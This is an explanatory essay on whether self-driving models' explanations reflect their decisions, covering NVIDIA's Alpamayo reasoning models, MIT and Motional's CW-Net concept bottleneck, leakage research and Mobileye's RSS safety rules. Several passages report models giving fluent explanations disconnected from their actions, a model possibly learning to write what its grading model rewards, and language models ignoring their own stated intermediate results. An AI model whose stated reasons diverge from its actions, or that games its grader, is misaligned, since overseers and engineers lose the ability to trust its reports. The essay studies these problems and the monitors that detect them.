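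The action expert reads the same cache. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), each of its layers can access the whole cache of the matching backbone layer, which covers the images, the car's motion, the prompt and the written reason. The text can therefore influence the path directly. The images can too, so the action expert can produce a good path without using the text. The backbone also draws on the images when it computes the cache entry for each word, so the entry gives the action expert more information than the word gives a reader. The entry for "pedestrian", for example, may include the person's position and speed.

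The action expert produces 64 pairs of numbers, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair is an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. A standard formula for a moving vehicle converts the pairs into positions, so the path respects basic limits on how a car can move.

To get the 64 pairs, the action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in steps, a method called flow matching. In training, it receives a mixture of random noise and the recorded motion and has to predict the difference between the two. Suppose the random starting value for the first acceleration is +1 metre per second squared and the recorded driver braked at −2. The correct difference is −3. Ten steps that each add a tenth of −3 turn +1 into −2. On the road there is no recorded driver, so the action expert has to estimate the difference from the cache:

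new motion = old motion + step size × v(old motion, scene, reason).

Alpamayo's written reason is an input to v, the network's estimate, so the text can change the path, whereas OmniDrive's planning head does not take the text as an input. The formula does not determine how much Alpamayo's text changes the path, because a network can learn to give an input almost no influence.

In NVIDIA's measurements on a workstation graphics card, writing a 40-token reason took 70 of the 99 milliseconds that the model needed for each plan. Without the text, the same model needed 29 milliseconds. NVIDIA treats 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for driving in real time, so a much longer explanation would have exceeded it.

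### Labels that connect a cause to a decision

NVIDIA's researchers found three faults in existing collections of driving explanations. Some explanations were too vague to correspond to any particular manoeuvre, such as "be cautious". Some listed facts that had little to do with the decision, such as sunny weather. Others cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted, because the annotator had watched the whole clip. BDD-X's annotators could have made the same error, since they could wind the video forward.

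NVIDIA's labelling scheme addresses each fault. Annotators choose at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list of 15. The seven speed decisions include "yield" and "follow the vehicle ahead", and the eight steering decisions include "lane change" and "turn". Annotators then justify their choice with "critical components", the things in the scene that directly influenced the decision. The set of components is open-ended because nobody can list in advance everything a driver might respond to.

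To keep later events out of the reason, the scheme splits each clip at a keyframe, usually half a second before the car changes its behaviour. The labelling then has two stages:

1. The annotator watches the two seconds before the keyframe and lists the critical components.
2. The annotator watches the next six seconds, discards the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, picks the first decision after the keyframe, and writes a reason that uses only the components from the first stage, plus route or traffic-rule information where it applies.

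A second annotator checks every label, and a separate team audits 10 to 20% of them. One of the checking rules addresses how to divide credit between several causes. If the car stops behind another car at a red light, the annotator should name the car in front, because it is the more immediate cause. This makes the labels uniform, but the choice is a convention, since the driver would have had to stop for the light even without the car in front. A model that learns from these labels will name the car in front in such scenes, regardless of which cue its own path depended on.

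People wrote or verified only about a tenth of the labels. For the rest, NVIDIA used large vision-language models such as GPT-5. NVIDIA gives the labelling model the video and the car's recorded path and manoeuvres, and instructs it to look for causes only in the first two seconds. Like the BDD-X annotators, the model already has the action and supplies a reason for it. The dataset covers 700,000 video segments.

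NVIDIA also had GPT-5 grade the labels by answering true-or-false questions about the decision, its causes and the connection between them. The structured labels scored 132.8% higher for causal relationships than free-form explanations. Using one model family both to write and to grade the labels could inflate the result, but NVIDIA found 92% agreement between these grades and human judgements, which makes a large distortion less likely. However, like GPT-5, the human judges could assess only whether the reason made sense for the recorded drive.

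### Training for agreement between text and path

In the first training stage, the backbone learns to produce motion as well as text. In the second, called supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce the labelled reason and the recorded path for each scene. Because the reason comes first, the quantity that training maximises splits into two parts:

log p(reason, path | scene) = log p(reason | scene) + log p(path | scene, reason).

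The first part rewards the model for writing the labeled reason, and the second rewards it for predicting the path from the scene and that reason. If the images alone are enough to predict the path, the model can score well on the second part without using the reason. *Alpamayo-R1* acknowledges that this stage does not enforce agreement between text and path, and that the model may cite causes that are not in the scene.

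The third stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to the same scene and training makes the better ones more likely. NVIDIA scores each answer, which consists of a reason and a path, on three things:

- A large reasoning model grades the reason from 0 to 5. It compares the text with the labelled reason and also receives the last camera images before the decision.
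- A set of rules checks whether text and path agree. The rules convert the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" and "go straight", and work out from the text what the car was supposed to do. The answer gets 1 if speed and steering both match, and 0 if either does not or if the rules cannot interpret the text.
- A third score covers the path itself, with penalties for distance from the recorded path, collisions and jerky motion.

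An answer's weight in training depends on how its score compares with the average for its group. Suppose the model writes "yield to the pedestrian" four times, but only two of the four paths slow down, while the other two keep their speed. The agreement score is 1 for the first two answers and 0 for the others, so they fall ½ above and ½ below the average. Each answer's weight is exp(β × difference), where β sets how sharply training favours the better answers. With β at 1, an answer that slows down gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that doesn't. A further term keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned in the second stage.

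NVIDIA tested this stage on a small version of the model with half a billion weights. In this table, displacement error is the average distance between matching points on the model's most likely path and the recorded path. A close encounter is contact or near contact with another road user.

| Training | Grade of the reason (0–5) | Agreement of text and path | Displacement error | Close encounters |
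| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reason and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus rewards for reason, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

The second row is the most informative. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reason, the grade rose by 45%, but the text and the path agreed less often than before. *Alpamayo-R1* describes such explanations as fluent but causally disconnected.

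Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 0.85, which is 37% above the supervised model's 0.62, and brought the path closer to the recorded one. This is good evidence that the reward does what NVIDIA designed it to do. But the model improved on scores it was trained to maximise, so part of the rise in the grade may come from learning to write what the grading model scores highly. The model can also earn the agreement reward in two ways. It can make its path follow its text, or it can predict the path it was going to take anyway and describe that. The rules give both the same score, but the written reason affects the driving only in the first case.

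### Does writing reasons improve the driving?

NVIDIA's best-known figure is a 12% improvement in planning accuracy on challenging scenes. The measure is generous because the model proposes six paths and is scored only on the one closest to the recorded drive, whereas a car has to choose one. NVIDIA compared versions of the same model trained on the same clips. One learned to output only a path, one a short list of manoeuvres and then a path, and one a written reason and then a path. The table gives the average distance from the recorded path in metres over six seconds. "Route" means that the model also received directions.

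| Test | Path only | Manoeuvres, then path | Reason, then path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General scenes, 0.5 billion weights, no route | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| General scenes, 3 billion weights, no route | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| General scenes, 0.5 billion weights, route | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Challenging scenes, 0.5 billion weights, route | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The version with written reasons does best in every row. For the small model with a route, its advantage over the path-only version grows from about 5% on general scenes to more than 12% on challenging ones, which fits the claim that reasoning helps most in unusual situations. But about half of that gain on challenging scenes already appears in the version that lists only manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", without causes. The manoeuvres account for about 70% of the gain for the larger model, but they make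 the result slightly worse for the small model without a route. The causes therefore seem to add something, though less than the 12% figure suggests.

*Alpamayo-R1* also reports tests in a simulator, where the model's choices affect what its cameras show next. In 75 difficult 20-second scenes, the path-only version left the road in 17% of runs and the version that writes reasons did so in 11%, a reduction of 35%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, the reported 25% reduction, but the margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so chance could explain the difference. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA counted only the close encounters for which the model's car was responsible, the two versions were practically equal, at 0.86 and 0.87. The other road users in the simulator followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car. NVIDIA's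 overview of the Alpamayo family, *LLM Info* (2026), lists the 35% as the reduction in close encounters, but in the paper's results it is the reduction in runs that left the road.

NVIDIA also put the model in a test car, which drove through city traffic without human intervention. The paper presents this as a demonstration and doesn't report how far the car drove or make any comparison.

These comparisons don't show why the version with reasons drives better. Its training data included extra information about which objects matter, which could have improved the backbone's internal state even if the action expert makes little use of the finished sentence. The gain could therefore come from learning from reasons during training, from using them while driving, or from both. A developer who wants better driving may not care which, but the sentence helps explain why the car braked only if the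 model used it while driving. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the text while leaving the images alone, which independent groups have since done with driving VLAs.

### Released models and present claims

In January 2026, NVIDIA renamed Alpamayo-R1 as Alpamayo 1 and released a version with 10 billion weights, the first that people could download. According to the documentation in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1*, this version went through only the supervised stages, without reinforcement learning, which NVIDIA had introduced to make the text and path agree. The 45% gain in the grade for the model's reasons and the 37% gain in agreement therefore don't apply to it.

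NVIDIA added a reinforcement learning stage in the next release, Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) announced the model in March and credited this stage with specific improvements. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights NVIDIA released in August 2026, was also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Weights | Reinforcement learning | Distance from recorded path | Reasoning benchmark |
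| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | No | 1.22 m | No score listed |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | Yes | 0.916 m | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | Yes | 0.911 m | 0.433 |

The figures are from NVIDIA's overview, and the distances again count the best of six paths. The improvement from Alpamayo 1 to 1.5 cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, because NVIDIA also changed the backbone. The overview's benchmark table has no score for agreement between text and path in the newer models. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model included in the table for reference, scores 0.502 on the reasoning benchmark, higher than either Alpamayo model. A model can therefore write better reasons about driving scenes than the model that plans the path, so the benchmark evidently measures the quality of the commentary.

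On its developer page, NVIDIA promises to move beyond "black-box" path planning with readable explanations of a vehicle's decisions. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) claims that these explanations improve safety audits and build trust. In its announcement of Alpamayo 2 Super, the company adds that developers can connect what the model observed to the action it selected, and that the written reasons support work towards ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles.

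The most ambitious claim is in the overview, where NVIDIA says Alpamayo's reasons can be used to find out whether a failure lay in perception, reasoning or action. That would restore much of the information investigators had in the Tempe log. If the model wrote "clear road ahead" just before hitting somebody, engineers would suspect perception. If it wrote "yield to the pedestrian" and kept going, they would suspect the step from text to path. Both diagnoses assume that the sentence describes what the path depended on. But a network could write "clear road ahead" even when the activations that the action expert uses contain a strong signal for the pedestrian.

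Some of the benefits do not depend on that assumption. *Alpamayo-R1* mentions that the reasoning could be checked while the car is driving. A monitor could compare the text with the path, using the same kind of rules that supply the agreement reward, and raise an alarm when the text calls for yielding but the path does not slow. Such a mismatch is useful to know about whether or not the text had any influence. Alpamayo 2 Super can draw a box around the part of the image that an answer refers to, so a person can check whether a pedestrian mentioned in the answer is there. A written reason also gives an engineer a specific hypothesis to test. If the reason given is a pedestrian, the engineer can remove the pedestrian and run the model again, which is far quicker than testing every object in the scene.

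Passengers may never receive explanations from Alpamayo itself, because NVIDIA now presents the released models as teachers that run in data centres. Developers use the teachers' outputs or internal features to train smaller student models, which then drive the cars. NVIDIA expects the first production vehicles of this kind around the end of 2026 or early 2027. If a student learns only the paths, it can't produce written reasons. An engineer could use the teacher to explain the student's braking from the recorded video, but the teacher would be explaining another driver's decision, as the BDD-X annotators did.

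## The case for making decisions pass through named concepts

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to give up practices like using a teacher model to explain a student's braking. She mainly objected to using an opaque model to make decisions and fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs as an explanation. If the second model matched the first completely, she argued, nobody would need the first. In practice the two differ. An explanation that agrees with the original model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader can't tell which kind of case they have.

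Even a perfect match in the answers would not show that two models work the same way, because they can reach the same answer from different inputs. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its secret formula with a simple model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin pointed out that the approximation could depend on race even if the original formula did not.

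Rudin wanted developers to build models whose calculations people can follow. A list of three rules that used only age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk-scoring tool. Her claim that readable models need not be less accurate is strongest for data like these, where each input already means something to a person. A single pixel has no such meaning, and nobody has found a short list of rules for deciding from pixels when to brake. Some researchers have therefore compromised for driving by letting an opaque network process the scene but requiring the decision to depend on named quantities.

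### From internal state to named scores

The general design is a concept bottleneck model. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) divides it into a concept predictor f, which turns the input x into scores for named concepts, and a second function g, which turns those scores into the output:

y = g(f(x)).

In a driving network, f includes all the layers that process the scene. The last of them holds a list of numbers without labels, and the concept layer combines these into one raw score for each concept. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts a raw score s into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw score of 2 for "pedestrian on the crossing" becomes 0.88, and a raw score of −2 for "approaching stopped vehicle" becomes 0.12. The final stage might then compute

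brake = 0.6 × pedestrian + 0.4 × stopped vehicle = 0.53 + 0.05 = 0.58.

Anyone can see that the pedestrian score contributed 0.53 of the 0.58. The final stage receives only these scores, so any two scenes with the same scores get the same braking. The connections alone guarantee this, as with OmniDrive's planning head.

Named concepts also make interventions easier. To find out what the pedestrian score contributed, an engineer can set it to 0 and leave the other score unchanged, and the braking falls to 0.05. The engineer doesn't have to erase a person from a camera frame, which would leave a gap that could itself affect the network's output. In Alpamayo, by contrast, the images can influence the driving decision without passing through the written reason.

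An explanation can describe the network's calculation accurately and still be wrong about the street, because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that a concept's name matches what is in the scene. "Pedestrian on the crossing" is a label people gave to a number, and training only pushes that number up in scenes people labelled that way. If the painted stripes alone raise it to 0.88, the car brakes just as hard as it would if a pedestrian had raised it to 0.88, and the explanation still names a pedestrian when the crossing is empty.

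### What CW-Net changes in a planner

The most developed example in driving is the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net, from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues described it in a 2024 preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. Nature published a version with different user studies in September 2026.

CW-Net sits inside the planner of a modular car, which receives the perception system's list of objects together with the map and the route. The original planner learned from 80 hours of expert human driving and works in three steps:

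1. One part of the network condenses the scene into a list of numbers, and another proposes a set of candidate trajectories.
2. An encoder combines the scene with each candidate i, producing a list of numbers zᵢ for each.
3. A reward layer turns each zᵢ into a single number, which is higher the more the trajectory resembles human driving. The car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

Kenny and colleagues removed the reward layer and put two new parts in its place. The concept classifier C turns zᵢ into scores for types of situation, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". A new reward layer R′ then works from those scores alone:

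rewardᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

They froze the rest of the network and trained both new parts together. The training pushed the concept scores to match labels for the type of scene, and the rewards to favour the trajectory that the original planner would have chosen. The labelled data contained 130 million examples, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*.

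In simulated drives on nuPlan, a public planning benchmark, the planner with CW-Net scored within 1% of the original on every measure. The original was competitive with the leading entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at pulling away from a standstill. Despite their similar averages, the two planners can choose differently in a particular scene. A CW-Net explanation describes the planner with CW-Net in it, so it avoids Rudin's objection only while that planner is driving.

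The scores were much less accurate as labels. On held-out scenes, the preprint reports an average recall of 77%, so the classifier found about three-quarters of the scenes that carried a given label. Average precision was 23%, so when the classifier assigned a label, it was usually wrong. Overall accuracy was 54%. These figures seem inconsistent with MIT News's statement that the size of the dataset lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published version's validation results also contain classification errors.

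The dashboard also leaves out part of the decision. It shows the concept scores of the winning trajectory, as percentages. The network chose that trajectory because it had the highest reward, so a person who wants to know why the car stopped would also need the scores for the trajectories on which it kept going. The concepts are used only to rank the candidate trajectories. The part of the network that proposes the candidates does not use the concepts, so if it proposes no good trajectory, the scores won't show why.

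### A traffic cone and a cyclist

Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net in a Motional car on a closed course and a private lot. A safety driver sat at the wheel with the explanations on a screen, and an engineer and a researcher rode along. Tomov (2026), one of the study's senior members, adds in the Motional article *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps, so it had faults the explanations could reveal.

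At one spot, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The display showed the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" peaking shortly before each stop, although the road ahead was empty. When the researchers removed the cone and repeated the drive, the car stopped in the same place, and its speed and the concept's probability followed almost the same curves as before. The distance between the curves from before and after the removal was 1.12 for the concept and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for unrelated events.

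Removing the cone proved that the car would stop without it, but not that the stopped-vehicle score caused the stop, since something else at that location could have both raised the score and stopped the car. The evidence for the score's role is that the reward layer received only the concept scores, and that across the tests the car tended to slow when this concept's probability rose above 0.5. An engineer could settle the question by lowering that one score for every candidate path and checking whether a different path wins. None of this explains why the score rose on an empty road.

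In the cyclist case, by contrast, the car repeatedly approached a cyclist and always stopped safely, so the driver had good reason to think the planner was responding to the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. As the driver noticed this, he or she began to engage the self-driving mode at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists. The planner had chosen trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based safety system had overridden it and braked.

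This is the study's best argument for concept scores. A driver who watched only the car would have grown more confident with every stop, and "stopping for the cyclist" would have been a convincing but false explanation of the planner's behaviour. The low score was a sign of a fault before anyone had found it, but it could not show what the fault was. With a classifier this inaccurate, a reading below 1% could also have meant that the planner was responding to the cyclist and the label was wrong. The stop came from a system outside CW-Net, so the scores on the screen were for a path the car never followed.

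In a third case, the car got stuck just before a passenger pick-up zone. The driver blamed the zone, but the display showed a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car set off. The researchers used a variant of CW-Net here in which the concept scores run alongside the decision and do not feed into it. The built-in guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the explanation is supported only by what happened when the driver moved the car. This is weaker evidence than removing a single cone, because moving the car changes its position relative to everything around it.

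### What the explanations did for people

In the preprint's online user study, 120 people went through the three situations from the driver's position. One group saw the concept explanations, and the other saw a generic explanation so that both had something to read. Everyone then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.37 with the concept explanations and 5.46 with the generic one, a large difference of about 1.6 standard deviations.

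The people in this study gave up a false belief when a display contradicted it, in three situations where the researchers already knew the display was right. They might have given up a true belief just as readily if the display had been wrong, and with a precision of 23%, the display would be wrong often enough for this to matter.

Participants in the Nature version's studies had a more useful task, which was to predict what the car would do. The Rundown reports that one study involved nine Motional experts and 30 other people. Another analysed 99 participants and compared the concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The concepts improved predictions, including those about surprising events. Human drivers were at the wheel in the second study's public-road recordings. The results cover only understanding and prediction, so whether CW-Net would prevent crashes is still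 unknown. The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited set of situations, and say that drivers needed time to make sense of the percentages.

### Extra information in the scores

Kenny and Tomov both call CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful", on the grounds that the decision depends only on the concepts. Research on concept bottlenecks in general has found a weakness in this reasoning. A concept's score has many decimal places, and during training the network can learn to use them to pass on information unrelated to the concept's name, a problem called leakage.

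Take a network that gives "pedestrian on the crossing" a score of 0.95 when the road is wet and 0.75 when it is dry. A person reads both as "pedestrian". The final stage can learn to brake early at 0.95 and late at 0.75, so the wet road affects the braking under the pedestrian's name. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control* measures this as

I(y; ĉ | c),

the information that the exact score ĉ gives about the decision y once the rounded yes-or-no value c is known. If half the pedestrian scenes are wet, the rounded value leaves an even guess between early and late braking, and the exact score settles it. The leakage in those scenes is one bit.

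*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial datasets in which the concepts held no information about the right answer. A model that passed exact concept scores to its final stage still classified the examples with high accuracy, so the scores must have carried information about the answer. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduced accuracy to about 0.5, as it should.

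*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that even accurate concept scores can leak, and proposes a test. The test trains one simple classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's scores, starting with the concepts least relevant to the task. If the classifier trained on the scores predicts the answer better, the difference is leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compared pairs of models that had similar results on the usual accuracy measures and found that they leaked by different amounts.

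CW-Net is susceptible to leakage because its reward layer receives the raw scores, before they are converted to percentages, and because training on the driving target helped shape those scores. The planner also drives almost exactly like the original, even though its labels are wrong most of the time. Leakage would explain this, though coarse labels might be enough for most driving.

A label for the type of scene applies equally to every candidate path. If the concept scores contained only this label, every path would have the same scores and the same reward, and the planner could not choose between them. When a concept describes the scene, the planner therefore has to rank the paths by finer differences in their scores, and a reader can't tell from the displayed concept names what those differences represent.

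Rounding, the obvious remedy, would produce those ties and discard the concept network's uncertainty, because 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. The 2022 paper keeps some of the uncertainty by running the concept network many times with random parts switched off, rounding each result and averaging. Another option is to accept that the list of concepts is incomplete and give the final stage information about the scene that bypasses them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such side channels as a form of leakage, but also notes that a model designed with one can perform much worse when it has to rely on the concepts alone.

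A low leakage score does not prove that a bottleneck works, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs as the extra information that each predicted concept carried about the answer. The standard bottleneck scored 0.052, and the highest score was 0.108. ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts explain almost nothing about the answer. An engineer who wants to rely on a concept layer has to check both that the decision depends on the concept scores and that those scores contain little information beyond the concepts they are named after.

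Even with leakage, equal scores are still guaranteed to produce equal rewards, and changing a score still shows what depends on it. But leakage makes the word attached to a score a less reliable description of what the score measures, and passengers see only the words.

### Who chooses the words

A concept layer can report only the concepts someone listed. The policies that Jeon and colleagues probed had apparently learned to use other cars to tell where the road goes, and few people would have listed "road direction inferred from traffic" as a concept. If such a cue is missing, a strict bottleneck prevents the planner from using it, and the driving may suffer. A leaky bottleneck lets the planner use the cue, but labeled as a different concept. Free-text explanations can at least include cues that nobody anticipated.

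Developers can add concepts to the list, which MIT News mentions as a next step, but each new concept needs labelled examples. Software can also search for useful concepts without a list, but then somebody has to work out what each one means, as with the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

A fixed list still has an advantage over free text because it gives each concept a score at every moment of every drive. Engineers can plot that score against speed across all their tests, as Kenny and colleagues did for stopped vehicles, and can notice when it stays low but should be high. In the cyclist case, the warning was a score that failed to rise, which was visible because someone had put cyclists on the list.

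### The part before the scores

CW-Net left the scene encoder, the trajectory generator and the encoder that joins them unchanged, so all three are as opaque as before. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can attribute a stop to the scene's similarity to training scenes of stopped vehicles, but can't explain what made it similar. In the case of the empty road beside the cone, an engineer most needed to know what that similarity was. Rudin asked for models that people can follow from input to output, but a concept layer makes only the last step readable.

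The usual reply is that a smaller question is easier to investigate. The test narrowed the engineers' question from why the car was braking to why the stopped-vehicle score was rising at one spot on the course. They could then search the scene for whatever raised the score and look through the training scenes labeled "stopped vehicle".

PW-Net, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, goes further by comparing the current scene with stored examples, called prototypes. A person who sees the example can judge whether it has anything in common with the current scene. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining prototypes with named concepts. However, the network measures similarity in its internal numbers, so two scenes that are close by that measure may look quite different to a person.

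## The case for written rules that bind the decision

People could read CW-Net's concept scores, but nothing in CW-Net tied a score to a particular action. A high score for "close to cyclist" could raise or lower a trajectory's reward, depending on what the network had learned. Some engineers would rather write rules for what the car must do, such as "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, stop before the line", and make the car follow them.

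How much such a rule guarantees depends on its connection to the driving network:

| Connection | What engineers do | What they can then claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule describes the network | Compare the rule with the network's decisions in many scenes | Exceptions are rare in scenes like those tested |
| The rule checks the output | Reject or replace any trajectory that breaks the rule | The car will not follow such a trajectory, if the check works and a permitted alternative exists |
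| The rule replaces the network | Let the rule choose the action | The rule is the actual reason for the choice |
| A proof covers the network | Prove that no input in a stated set makes the network break the rule | The network obeys the rule for every input in that set |

### Rules that describe the network

Suppose engineers suspect that a network brakes whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing. They run it on 300 recorded scenes of this kind, and it brakes in all of them. If the network failed in a fraction p of such scenes, the probability of 300 independent successes would be

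(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 0.01, this is about 0.049. If the failure rate were 1% or more, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

That is a weak assurance for a car that meets pedestrians at 50 crossings a day, because a 1% failure rate would mean a failure every two days on average. The engineers would need about three million scenes without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million. The bound also applies only to scenes like the ones they sampled, so if all 300 came from daytime recordings, it doesn't cover night driving.

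A rule that agrees with a system's decisions may still have no part in producing them. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested for this in twelve language models, though not in driving. Each model wrote down an intermediate result before answering, and a fixed rule determined which answer followed from that result. In one task, the model graded a chemistry answer by marking six to eight statements true or false, each worth a set number of points, and then gave a total. The researchers changed some of the true/false marks and asked for the total again, without changing the student's answer. If a model had marked only two items as true, worth 3 and 2 points, and the researchers changed the second to false, the total should have fallen from 5 to 3.

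These are the results for Qwen-3 32B, an open model with 32 billion weights:

| Task | Intermediate result | Answer follows from it before the edit | Answer follows both before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading chemistry answers | True-or-false checklist | 85% | 75% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 85% | 50% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 57% | 47% |
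| Predicting a program's output | Value of each variable, step by step | 66% | 24% |

The average drop across the models was around 18 to 23 percentage points in three of the tasks and smaller in the table task. In many of the claim-checking cases, the model didn't decide by its own checklist, or at least not by the checklist alone, although someone reading its answers before the edit would have concluded that it did.

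Some of the models may have tried to use the edited result but miscalculated the answer. To test this, Somov and colleagues had the models pass the intermediate result to a small program that applied the rule. The gap then fell below 3 percentage points in most cases, which suggests that miscalculation caused much of it. But when the models predicted a program's output without this help, some of the most capable models followed the edit least. The largest, with 235 billion weights, fell from 74% to 16%, probably because it worked out the answer from the program code and ignored the edited values. A driving model could similarly work from its camera images and ignore the intermediate result.

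Telling the models more firmly to follow the edited result had mixed effects. Training them on examples of following it helped more, and raised one smaller model from 52% to 73% on the grading task. The most reliable remedy was the small program, which worked because the rule now computed the answer itself. All twelve models were open, and the researchers had switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning, so newer reasoning models may behave differently.

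### Checks that override the network

Engineers can leave the network as it is and put a check between it and the controls. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed the best-known rule set for such a check, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. The car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must take right of way only when others give it, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

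The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance. Suppose two cars are driving in the same lane at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. RSS works out how far each car would travel:

1. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time. It covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second.
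2. It then brakes at 4 m/s², the least braking it promises, and needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 metres to stop.
3. The front car brakes at 8 m/s², the most that RSS assumes it will do, and stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.

The rear car needs 65.375 metres and the front car only 25, so the gap must be at least 40.375 metres, or about 40.4. In general,

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max),

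where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is its least braking and b_max is the front car's greatest braking. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. It is enough to compare the stopping points because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is always the slower one, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

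*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of RSS, explains that the network may choose any acceleration within the car's limits as long as the gap is large enough. When the gap becomes too small, the car must make the "proper response", which here means braking at 4 m/s² or more after the response time, until the gap is safe again.

The proof that the car never hits the one in front uses induction, showing that each safe period leads to another. The car sets off with a safe gap. The gap must become unsafe before the car can hit the one in front, and at that moment the gap is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The car then either regains a safe gap or stops and may not set off again until the gap is safe. The same argument then applies to the next period.

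The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses.
- The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² until then, and can brake at 4 m/s² on the road it is on.
- The measured gap and speeds are correct, and the computers and brakes work.
- The car sets off with a safe gap.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians, where the car also has to know which routes others may take and who has priority. RSS guarantees that the car will not cause an accident, by its own definition of who is responsible. It does not guarantee that the car will never crash, because a car with traffic on every side can't prevent another driver from hitting it. If every road user followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no accidents.

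RSS's definition of responsibility can lead to uncomfortable results. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light and the car has a green one. RSS lets the car keep its normal speed. The car must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it still has room to stop. But if the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop and the car hits them, RSS does not hold the car responsible.

The required gap depends on the assumed braking rates as well as the formula. If the front car could brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car would need another 5 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such caution would disrupt normal traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes a similar point about road surfaces. The safe gap on an icy hill differs so much from the gap on flat, dry pavement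 that people probably wouldn't want a car that always assumed the worst conditions. The paper instead suggests dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving safety separately in each.

RSS applies to any planner because it depends only on what the car does. Other checks work similarly. *SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability analysis, which computes every position a vehicle could reach within a set time, to a language model's driving decisions. Ma and Yu (2023), in *Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving*, added a layer that detects and corrects violations of traffic law on highways. Overall compliance rose from 13.85% to 84.46%, and the share of what they call active violations fell to zero. Monitors that compare a model's text with its path test whether the two agree, not whether the path is lawful.

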